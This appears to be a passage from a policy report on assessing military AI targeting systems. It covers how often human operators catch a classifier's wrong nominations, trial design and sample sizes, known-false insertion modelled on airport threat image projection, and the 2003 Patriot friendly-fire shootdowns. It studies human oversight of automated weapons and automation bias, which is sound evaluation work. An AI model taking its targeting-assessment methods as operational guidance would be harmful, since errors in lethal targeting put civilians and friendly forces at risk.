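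What an investigator finds on replay is therefore a poor guide to what an operator will notice live. Seeing the child would have warned the team about bystanders, but it would not have shown them that they had the wrong vehicle, because a car's appearance rarely reveals whether its driver is planning a bombing.

In the strike at Barisha, Syria, Maven reportedly flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed. Shabibi adds that most US surveillance was trained on Baghdadi's compound, about 300 m away, which may explain why the observers missed it. Under the Army's definition, a detection like Maven's was a reason to look closer. It is not publicly known whether anyone did, or how clear the image was when the ground commander called in the attack.

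The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm, but without the video nobody outside the military can judge whether a closer look would have supported the decision to attack. Sharper video might have shown whether the men carried weapons, but three unarmed men in a vehicle could still have looked suspicious so close to the raid.

### Stating image quality and adding other evidence

A catch rate of 80% means little without the image quality at which it was measured. Suppose operators in a trial see every vehicle at 0.2 m per pixel, but in service half of the wrong nominations appear at 0.4 m per pixel. By the recognition figures in the earlier table, the catch rate would drop to 53%, and operators would approve 21 civilian vehicles instead of 9.

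An accuracy claim should therefore give the number of line pairs across the object, the type of camera, whether operators saw video or stills, and the compression, frame rate, delay and display size. Boettcher and colleagues tested each camera at six to eleven levels of blur, which produces a curve of accuracy against image quality. With such a curve, an assessor could estimate the catch rate for the mix of images that operators see in service, as long as the test scenes are realistic.

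If the available images are too poor, other evidence may help. Suppose a second source flags 60% of the wrong nominations that operators would otherwise approve and 10% of the correct ones, and operators reject whatever it flags. In the original running example, wrong approvals fall from 9 to about 4, and correct approvals from 81 to 73. This assumes that the second source errs independently of the operators. A second camera filming through the same dust, or a database that supplied the original nomination, will flag fewer of the operators' mistakes. People who have already heard the first conclusion, as the helicopter crews at Uruzgan had, will also flag fewer.

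The evidence must also concern the object itself. At Uruzgan, soldiers intercepted radio messages in which Taliban fighters called for reinforcements. The messages came from a separate source, but they made every vehicle in the area look suspicious and did not show which ones carried fighters. A signal traced to one of the trucks would have been better evidence. If the software nominates a truck of farm workers, earlier footage of the men loading olives might help the operator more than a sharper image of the truck.

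## Designing trials with human operators

None of the experiments described so far measured how often a weapon's own operators catch its classifier's mistakes. Assessors have to run a trial with those operators to find out, because tests of the software alone cannot measure it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

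### Three measurements on the same recordings

Assessors would first collect recordings of military and civilian objects and establish what each object is. They would then take three measurements:

- The classifier processes every recording by itself, which gives its hit rate and false-alarm rate.
- Operators judge objects without any label, including some that the classifier did not nominate.
- Operators see the nominations on the display they use in service, and approve or reject them.

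The third measurement gives the system-level misidentification rate, and the other two help to explain it.

All three have to use the same recordings, because otherwise a difference in image quality could look like an effect of the label. But an operator who has already judged a tractor without a label may remember it when the label appears. Assessors can avoid this by splitting the recordings into two equal sets. Half of the operators judge the first set without labels and the second with them, and the other operators do the reverse. Each object is then judged both with and without a label, but no operator sees it twice.

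The wrong nominations should be mistakes that the classifier really made. In the West Point experiment, the researchers assigned wrong advice at random, so the aircraft that the AI got wrong were no harder to identify than the others. A real classifier's mistakes are often on objects that also confuse people. If the evidence in the running example has a correlation of 0.5, a trial that put wrong labels on randomly chosen civilian objects would predict 9 wrong approvals, but the weapon would produce 26.

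The recordings also have to be new to the classifier, because it will make unusually few mistakes on images it was trained on. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent set of test data that testers do not share with the developers.

### Who should take part

Students are easy to recruit in large numbers and are good enough for choosing between two interface designs. But their results are a poor guide to a weapon's catch rate, because most students cannot tell one military vehicle from another.

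The West Point estimates suggest that skill matters in two ways. Cadets resisted wrong advice more often than the public (69% against 34%) because they recognised more aircraft to begin with and gave up fewer correct answers. If the public had recognised as many aircraft as the cadets but still given up correct answers at their own rate, they would have resisted wrong advice 50% of the time. If they had instead kept their own recognition skill but given up correct answers at the cadets' rate, the figure would have been 46%. Each advantage therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap, although these figures are rough and cadets are not operators.

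Operators fresh from a training course know the vehicles and the interface, but they have not yet spent months watching a classifier that seems to be right. Serving crews have that experience, along with any habits and shortcuts they have developed, so they are the best people for the final measurement. Their experience does not guarantee a high catch rate, since the hospital radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers.

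The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assessing training on representative personnel instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. A military may still be tempted to send its best crew to a trial, or to coach one for it. If a coached crew catches 90% of the wrong nominations and ordinary crews catch 70%, a trial with that crew would predict 4 or 5 wrong approvals in the running example, when the real number would be 13 or 14.

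Using volunteers can also bias the result, since they may be keener or less tired than their colleagues. Assessors can draw names at random from the duty roster and run the trial during working hours. Some people will still decline, so assessors should record the experience and current workload of those who do, to see whether they differ from those who accept.

### The lethal-force experiment

The virtual-reality study *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* is a useful model for laying out a trial. Each soldier guarded a checkpoint and made 72 decisions in a two-hour session. A uniformed figure appeared 50 or 100 m away and walked towards the soldier, who had about 16 or 22 seconds to shoot him or let him pass. The figure's camouflage was friendly, enemy or a blend of the two, so the researchers knew the right answer even when the pattern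 was 51% enemy. Every soldier saw each combination of pattern and starting place under three conditions: a yellow box around the figure, a soft yellow glow, and no highlight. The order of the conditions varied between soldiers.

Soldiers misjudged 31% of the friendly figures and 15% of the enemies, and highlighting did not change the overall error rate. This result is of little use for studying confirmation, because the software highlighted every approaching figure, friend or enemy. The highlights therefore gave soldiers no information, right or wrong, about identity. To measure a catch rate, the researchers would have to add a label such as "enemy" and make it wrong some of the time.

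The kind of mistake soldiers made also depended on how clear the pattern was. They more often let an enemy pass when the pattern was clear, and more often shot a friend when it was blended. A trial that used only clear images could therefore make operators look cautious even though in service they would be quick to approve doubtful targets.

A targeting trial would need to change two features of the study. Soldiers noticed 87.5% of the civilians they had to watch for, but a civilian appeared in about 80% of the decisions, always in one of the same four windows, and the researchers suspected that soldiers had learned to expect one. In a targeting trial, bystanders should appear unexpectedly. The researchers also discarded 12% of the decisions, mainly those in which the soldier never looked at the figure or took more than five seconds to do so. They wanted to exclude technical faults and drowsiness,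 which is reasonable in a study of display design. A trial of the catch rate has to keep such cases, because approving a target without looking at it is one of the errors it should count.

### The Air Force experiments

*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes four experiments with staff at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. In the first, 24 people looked for military targets in one, two or four drone videos at once. They found about 75% of the targets however many videos they watched, but their false alarms rose from 1.4 with one video to 4.8 with four. A trial that gave each operator only one video would not have shown this increase.

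In the second experiment, 18 people watched simulated videos of 250 parked vehicles and looked for ten with an open tailgate. For one group, software marked nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles. For another, it marked six targets and five other vehicles. A third group had no software. All three groups found 94–95% of the targets, so the task was too easy to show whether the software could help. Carretta and colleagues wrote that they should have tested the difficulty more thoroughly beforehand.

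This design could have produced a catch rate, because each person watched 14 scored videos and the six people with the worse software saw 420 wrong marks between them. But the published results do not separate false alarms on vehicles the software had marked from other false alarms. False alarms were rare in every group, so people probably rejected most of the wrong marks. However, an open tailgate is easier to check than the identity of a distant truck.

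The third experiment compared display sizes. When 16 people watched four videos at once, they averaged 3.3 false alarms with small displays and 1.9 with large ones, but found the same share of targets with both. Carretta and colleagues suggested that, with small displays, the operator or a second person could confirm each find from a snapshot or short clip. They also warned that this step could delay reports and cause people to miss other targets while checking.

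The fourth experiment comes closest to a trial of a weapon that fires on confirmation. Twelve men controlled 4, 8 or 16 simulated wide-area search munitions, small weapons that fly over an area looking for targets. They studied still laser-radar images of each target taken from several sides and then authorised attacks. In one mode they directed each munition by hand. In the other, software coordinated the munitions so that they would strike at nearly the same time.

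With 16 munitions, participants took an average of 105 seconds to plan and authorise the attacks by hand and 70 seconds with the software, or about 7 and 4 seconds per munition. They reported a lower workload with the software and attacked nearly all the targets in both modes. But the results count only attacks on high-priority and low-priority targets, not on civilian objects, so someone who approved everything might have scored just as well.

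Assessors could measure how often operators catch wrong nominations by adding civilian vehicles that a real classifier had mistaken for targets. They should also test whether approving attacks in a batch makes operators less careful. In the coordinated mode, no munition attacked until the operator had authorised every attack, so one doubtful target could delay the attacks on 15 others.

### Which kinds of realism matter

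No trial can reproduce the knowledge that a mistake will kill someone. Detailed scenery probably matters less than anything that changes how carefully operators look or how much evidence they require before confirming a target.

Some researchers award points to make participants care about the outcome, but the points also set how heavily each of the two kinds of mistake counts, so they can determine the catch rate. Assessors should instead give operators the rules of engagement and commander's guidance they would follow in service. The catch rate may change if those instructions change.

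Time limits should match the pace of real work, including its busiest periods. Assessors can measure how haste affects the catch rate by randomly assigning short and long limits to otherwise similar nominations. A trial with only one limit could not separate the effect of haste from the effect of difficult images.

Operators should also perform their usual other duties during the trial, because complacency may not appear without them. Someone playing the commander can ask for updates, and other staff can send messages at awkward moments. If analysts normally pass information to the person who approves attacks, the whole team should take part, because warnings can fail to reach that person, as happened at Uruzgan.

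Operators who know they are in a trial may check nominations more carefully than usual. Assessors can rarely hide the trial, because research rules generally require participants' consent, but they can tell operators that some nominations will be wrong without revealing how many or when. Running the trial within an exercise that lasts several days would give the novelty time to wear off. If operators caught a smaller share of the wrong nominations after the first day, that would suggest they had been unusually careful at first.

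The share of wrong nominations is the hardest feature to reproduce. People miss more errors when errors are rare, but a trial with few errors must run much longer to produce a precise estimate.

### How many nominations a trial needs

Suppose the true catch rate is 80% and assessors want a 95% confidence interval of 5 percentage points either way. If every judgment is independent, they need

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² = 246 wrong nominations

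In the running example, an interval of 75–85% corresponds to between 7 and 11 wrong approvals out of 45.

Judgments by the same operator are not independent, because some people are consistently better than others. Suppose the correlation between two judgments by one operator is 0.1, which means that individual catch rates have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The trial then has to be larger by a factor of

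1 + (wrong nominations per operator − 1) × correlation

With 20 wrong nominations per operator, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The trial then needs about 713 wrong nominations, which takes 36 operators. If only 5% of nominations are wrong, the operators must judge more than 14,000 nominations in total.

The table shows the alternatives. The last column uses the pace the Army hopes for, 72 seconds per nomination.

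| Wrong nominations per operator | Operators needed | Nominations per operator if 5% are wrong | Time per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 200 | 4 hours |
| 20 | 36 | 400 | 8 hours |
| 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 20 hours |
| 100 | 27 | 2,000 | 40 hours |

The trial needs at least 25 operators, however long each one works. The 420 wrong marks in the second Air Force experiment would have given only about as much information as 53 independent ones, because six people judged them all. If a team makes each decision together, the trial needs 36 teams. A correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would raise the number of operators from 36 to 83, so assessors should first run a small pilot to estimate the correlation.

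Assessing one particular targeting cell is easier. If all 20 members take part, there is no need to estimate how other people would perform, and about 11 wrong nominations per member are enough. The result would not apply to people who later replace them.

The objects need to vary as well, because some mistakes fool nearly everyone. Suppose two operators' judgments of the same object have a correlation of 0.2. If all 36 operators judge the same 20 wrong nominations, the margin of error is 9 points instead of 5. If they share 180 different ones, with four operators judging each, it is about 5.5 points. To produce 180 mistakes, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 5% has to process 3,600 civilian objects, and one with a rate of 0.5% has to process 36,000. Assessors can save work by running the classifier first, then checking the identity of every nominated object but only a random sample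 of the rest.

Comparing groups also takes many people. Suppose veterans catch 80% of wrong nominations and newcomers catch 70%. A trial that shows each person 20 wrong nominations needs about 43 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The small military experiments described earlier could easily have missed a difference of that size.

### Precision against realism

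If a third of the nominations are wrong, as in the running example, 36 operators can each judge 20 wrong ones in 72 minutes. If 5% are wrong, the same measurement takes each operator eight hours. One shift per operator is feasible, but it covers only one set of conditions. Measuring the catch rate equally precisely for every combination of day or night and video or still images would take each operator four shifts. If 1% of nominations are wrong, a single set of conditions takes 40 hours per operator.

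Giving operators more wrong nominations than they would see in service would shorten the trial, but it would probably also make them more suspicious and overstate the catch rate. A two-part trial limits this problem. Each of the 36 operators first judges 100 nominations, of which 5% are wrong, and then 60, of which a third are wrong. This takes a little over three hours. The first part measures the catch rate under realistic conditions to within about 7 points, and the second measures it when errors are common to within 5 points. The realistic part has to come first because people stay more alert to errors for a while after seeing many of them.

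Assessors may only need to show that the catch rate is above 70%, which takes a smaller trial. If the true rate is 80%, a trial with 18 operators and 345 wrong nominations has about an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 70%. If a realistic 5% of nominations are wrong, the trial needs 6,900 nominations in total, less than half the original number.

Suppose that, in a single session modelled on the lethal-force experiment, 40 soldiers each made 72 decisions about figures labelled "enemy", and half of the labels were wrong. If the soldiers caught 80% of the wrong labels, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one soldier's answers. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, each soldier would see three or four wrong ones, and the margin would widen to about 7 points. A 7-point margin is narrow enough to distinguish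 a catch rate of 80% from one of 50%, but not from one of 75%.

### What official guidance asks about operators

US rules require testers to consider the operator but do not require them to measure a catch rate. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational tests must evaluate how the AI model interacts with the human-machine team. They must also evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating how people and machine work together. A test team could satisfy these requirements with interviews and a few demonstrations, or with a trial like the one described here.

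The Department of Defense guidebook is advisory but more specific. It recommends measuring operators' trust in different conditions, comparing their reliance on the system with its actual performance, and testing whether people understand the displayed information during realistic surges of work. It calls for measures of operators' awareness of their surroundings that go beyond their own reports. It names automation bias as a risk. It also advises programmes to identify, as early as possible, any simulators they need for tests with people, but acknowledges that many programmes lack the time, money or staff for the extra testing that AI demands.

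*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 commentary in Just Security, argues that the US does not require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no standard for measuring whether they do. It proposes a pass/fail test of whether an algorithm refrains from recommending a strike when a protected emblem, such as a red cross, is present. A trial with operators could include any marked ambulances that the classifier nominates by mistake. However, to show with 95% confidence that operators approve fewer than 1% of these nominations, assessors would need 299 independent judgments with no approvals.

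The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires developers to involve users in testing and to show that the AI works across its intended operating conditions, including realistic edge cases. Research with human participants must follow separate ministry rules. The ministry describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools are still in development. It also reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

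The British requirement to involve users extends to software updates and to tests after developers retrain an AI system. A retrained classifier may make different mistakes, which operators may find easier or harder to spot, so the catch rate may change. On a 90-day cycle like Maven's, repeating the eight-hour trial with 36 operators for every version would take about 1,150 hours of operators' time a year. It would take less of their time to run the classifier on the old recordings after each update and call the operators back only if its wrong nominations have changed substantially.

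## Inserting known-false nominations in fielded systems

A trial measures the catch rate only on the days it runs. To track the rate over months of service, a military could occasionally show operators a nomination it knows to be wrong and record whether they reject it. This is called known-false insertion. Airports have tested their X-ray screeners in a similar way for more than 20 years.

### How an insertion works

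1. Assessors choose a recording of a civilian object whose identity they have confirmed, preferably one that the classifier really mistook for a target.
2. The software places it in an operator's live queue with the usual label, at a time the operator cannot predict.
3. The operator approves or rejects it, and the software records the decision.
4. Whatever the decision, the software keeps the nomination away from weapons and from anyone who could order an attack.
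5. Once the decision is final, a message informs the operator that the nomination was a test.
6. The software logs the result with the operator's name, the hour of the shift, the image quality and the type of object.

Choosing the recordings is hard because the classifier mistakes that a military knows about are mostly ones that an operator rejected. A collection built from them leaves out many of the most convincing mistakes. In the earlier example with civilian vehicles that resemble military ones, operators catch 55% of the wrong nominations, but assessors who inserted only mistakes that operators had caught would measure a catch rate of 66%. To avoid this overestimate, assessors can run the classifier on recordings and check every nomination against a separate source.

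### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security officers called screeners search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and bombs. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes another message that appears if the screener misses a projected item.

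The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote about it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspection.

Finding a projected bomb corresponds to rejecting a wrong nomination, so a screener's hit rate is comparable to an operator's catch rate. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest public analysis and covers 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added an item to 2.9% of bags, and the average screener saw 345 projections in half a year.

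Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many projections it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 projections per screener, and 0.9 required 357. By the eighth half-year, they required 189 and 728. With 60 projections per screener, the formula gives a reliability of 0.60 in the first half-year and 0.43 in the eighth. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual.

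Reliability fell because hit rates rose and the screeners' scores became more alike. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of the image set a year. A military that reuses a small set of wrong nominations would have the same difficulty interpreting a rising catch rate.

Buser and colleagues tested whether TIP scores predict how well screeners detect real threats. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones.

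### Artificial images and missing data

Unrealistic images may explain part of the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags and suitcases.

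Visible flaws affected detection rates less than easy backgrounds did. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. They estimated that without badly aligned items, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags, however, lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. If insertions overstated the catch rate in the running example by the same amount, operators who scored 80% would actually catch about 70%.

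TIP also does not provide a usable false-alarm rate. The system in Buser and colleagues' study recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners stopped, many for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Inserting only known-false nominations similarly leaves the wrongful rejection rate unmeasured, so assessors should also insert recordings of real military vehicles.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found simpler failures in the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) testing. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results in fiscal year 2013, some because officials had switched TIP off on new X-ray machines with incompatible software. TSA also did not analyse national trends in the results. GAO (2016) now lists its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

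When a contractor repeated the agency's covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had with local testers. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, since staff at some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. GAO separately examined body scanners, which flag suspicious areas for an officer to check, and found that the agency's figure for the whole system's performance did not account for the officers' ability.

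### Test cases in hospitals and sonar rooms

The breast-scan experiment described earlier also used insertion, with researchers slipping known cancers into hospital radiologists' normal work. The radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers during normal work than in a later, open test, so insertion can reveal errors that an open test would not.

Sonar provides a military precedent. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) added artificial signals to simulated watches and gave people feedback on their performance. In four experiments, and in a fifth with trained sonar operators, people detected targets much faster, and the benefit generally grew as the watch went on. They also needed less evidence to report a target and raised somewhat more false alarms, most of which they quickly corrected. An earlier US Navy system, described in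 *The NSMC Sonar Operator Alertness Research Apparatus*, played signals to listeners and recorded their responses, even aboard submarines under way, but it was a research tool.

It is unclear whether any military inserts known-false nominations into the queues of operators who confirm targets.

### What a given number of insertions can show

Suppose operators approve 12 of 60 insertions. Their estimated miss rate (1 minus the catch rate) is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 32%. If the true rate were below 11%, the chance of 12 or more approvals would be less than 2.5%. If it were above 32%, the chance of 12 or fewer would be less than 2.5%. In the running example, these limits correspond to 5 and 15 wrong approvals.

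If operators approve none of the 60, their true miss rate may still be above zero. The upper limit, p, is the rate at which they would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 4.9%

Dividing 3 by the number of insertions gives nearly the same answer.

| Insertions | Approved by operators | Estimated miss rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
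| 60 | 12 | 20% | 11% to 32% |
| 300 | 60 | 20% | 16% to 25% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | below 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | below 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | below 0.1% |

Assessors can detect a poor catch rate with a small number of insertions, but they need many more to confirm a nearly perfect one. If 20 operators each judge 100 nominations a day and 2% of those are insertions, assessors collect 60 results in a day and a half but need 75 days to collect 3,000. If testing started with a 90-day development cycle like Maven's, a new version of the classifier would arrive about two weeks after assessors had collected all 3,000.

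Pooling results across operators is the only quick way to reach such numbers, but the limits in the table assume independent answers. Suppose, as in the earlier trial calculations, that answers by the same operator have a correlation of 0.1. If 20 operators judge three insertions each, the 60 results are equivalent to 50 independent ones. If three operators judge 20 each, the results are equivalent to only about 21, and the interval around a 20% miss rate widens to roughly 6–43%.

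A pooled miss rate can also hide a dangerous operator. If 19 operators miss 15% of insertions and one approves every nomination, the group's miss rate is 19%, which looks unremarkable. That operator would stand out after five or six insertions, but assessors would need about 250 insertions per operator to distinguish someone who misses 15% from someone who misses 25%.

### Why the measured rate may be wrong

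Operators may recognise an insertion for reasons that have nothing to do with the object. If the software shows a recorded truck on a road that another drone's live video shows to be empty, they will reject it without judging what kind of truck it is. Assessors could add matching entries to the map and the intelligence database, but someone else might then mistake those entries for real ones.

Airports can partly solve this problem by showing screeners a complete prerecorded image of a bag with a bomb inside, instead of projecting a bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. They first check that the prerecorded image looks natural. This works only where screeners cannot see that the real bag is different, so it could work for a targeting operator who sees a single video feed but not for one who has several live sources.

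Insertions also make wrong nominations more common, which tends to raise the catch rate. If 0.5% of a classifier's nominations are wrong and assessors add one insertion for every 50 real nominations, about 2.5% of the nominations operators see will be wrong. The feedback may also raise the catch rate, since *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* (Diaz and Hancock, 2025) reports that telling people their results improves vigilance. Both effects are welcome, but they mean the measured rate applies only while the insertions continue. If a military measured a catch rate of 80% and then stopped the insertions, it could not assume that its operators would still catch 80% of wrong nominations.

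Regular tests can also lead operators to misread the absence of a test message. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected item. An operator might similarly reject an odd nomination, learn that it was not a test, and conclude it must be a real target. The software should therefore not let operators reverse a rejection just because no test message appeared.

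### Tests mistaken for real threats

In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test. According to AviationPros, the system did not respond, and officials closed the checkpoints for two hours. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, adds that staff searched the bags on the belt by hand and found nothing, because the bomb was only an image on the screen.

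A much more dangerous false alarm occurred on November 9, 1979, at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Its computers showed a mass missile attack because simulated data had entered the live warning system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The military scrambled fighters and launched an airborne command post. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

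Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests in the official investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. UPI (2019) reports the more definite popular version, in which an officer loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine.

NORAD responded by building a facility to test software away from the live system. Known-false insertion deliberately puts test data among real nominations. If an approved insertion reached a weapon, the weapon might attack whatever was at the test coordinates. Even if the weapon were blocked, a commander might send soldiers or a drone to investigate.

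In the Atlanta alarm, a missing message made a test look real. To guard against this, a weapon could refuse any nomination that lacks a valid mark certifying it as real. A lost mark would then prevent an attack, possibly a legitimate one. Test nominations should also have a different format from real ones everywhere except on the operator's screen. NORAD changed the format of its line-check messages after a faulty component caused two more false alarms in June 1980.

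Operators can also mistakenly reject real targets. If every test nomination is wrong, an operator who suspects that a nomination is a test will reject it, even if it shows a real rocket launcher about to fire on friendly troops. Including correct nominations among the tests weakens this incentive, but some operators may still treat anything unusual as a test.

The time lost is small on average. If a cell of 20 people makes 1,000 decisions an hour and 2% of them are on inserted nominations, the tests take up 24 minutes out of 20 hours of combined working time. But an insertion that arrives while soldiers are waiting for help could lead to deaths, and commanders would probably switch the tests off during heavy fighting. The results would then omit the periods when operators are most hurried.

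### Combat, training and replay

Inserting known-false nominations during training avoids most of these dangers. Crews can use their normal equipment with the weapons disconnected, and organisers can drive real farm vehicles past the sensors, much as airports send real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Real vehicles appear on every camera, so no one has to invent supporting data. But the operators know that a mistake will not kill anyone, and they may be better rested than they would be in combat.

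Assessors can also replay the queue from a recorded mission on a separate system and ask operators who have not seen it to judge each nomination at the original pace. This measures how often they catch the classifier's real mistakes, with no risk to the live system. The replay lacks the pressure of combat, and operators may recognize a well-known incident.

Alternatively, in a replay audit, reviewers examine the decisions that operators made during the mission. They must sample rejections as well as approvals. In the running example, operators approve 90 nominations and reject 45. Suppose reviewers examine a third of each and find that 3 of the 30 approvals and 12 of the 15 rejections were wrong nominations. Multiplying by three gives 9 wrong nominations approved and 36 rejected, a catch rate of 80%. If reviewers had examined only approvals, they would have learned that 10% of approved targets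 were wrong, but not how many wrong nominations the operators stopped.

Auditing a small sample of recordings gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, and reviewers need separate evidence of what each object was, which is often missing after a strike. But the recordings capture operators' decisions under real pressure, with the classifier's mistakes occurring at their natural frequency. Inserting known-false nominations during combat makes the right answer more certain, but that seems a weak reason to put false targets into a live weapon system when a military can audit recordings instead.

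## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software finds targets by applying programmed rules to radar tracks rather than by sorting images, but its crews had much the same job as the operators in the running example. They had to stop a wrong nomination, in this case a friendly aircraft marked with an enemy missile's symbol, before it led to an attack.

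### How crew and software divided the decision

Patriot's radar tracks each object in the air, and the software classifies it from its flight profile and other signs, such as whether it answers a coded radio query (identification friend or foe, or IFF). Two soldiers in a truck-mounted control station see the result as a symbol on a digital map. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes icons for friend, foe and unknown, and missiles have their own symbols. Riggs (2004), a television journalist who accompanied a Patriot unit in the war, reports in *Blue On Blue* that the soldiers have to open a separate page of data to check the evidence behind a symbol, such as the object's speed.

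Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if a person authorises the attack, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has studied Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely.

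When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley writes that the apparent success of those interceptions made the Army complacent about relying on automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

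At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its descent matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew saw the symbol for one heading straight at them. The Tornado did not answer an IFF query. The Patriot crew launched a missile in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the most detailed public account of the shootdown.

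The criteria were broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq much more closely.

The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's was not, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes it needed. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure in the aircraft might have disabled both modes.

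The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds for the same decision, though the two figures may measure different intervals. A crew with a minute could open the data page and call the neighbouring battery, while a crew with 10 seconds could do little more than accept or reject the symbol.

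The soldiers had followed their rules of engagement. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so their automation bias came partly from their training.

### The F-16

A day later, on March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that homed in on the radar and damaged it, the Associated Press reported. Nobody was hurt.

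Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the battery misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the controls to veto a launch. The pilot fired first, so it is unknown whether the battery would have fired.

The pilot had also mistaken a friend for an enemy. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that the pilot believed the signal came from an enemy missile system. That was a reasonable inference in enemy territory. Pilots also had reason to fear Patriot. Benjamin Lambeth, a historian of the air war quoted in a Trench Art article on the incident, wrote that many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi air-defence missile.

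### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Standby stopped the system from firing even in automatic mode, but this precaution failed on April 2.

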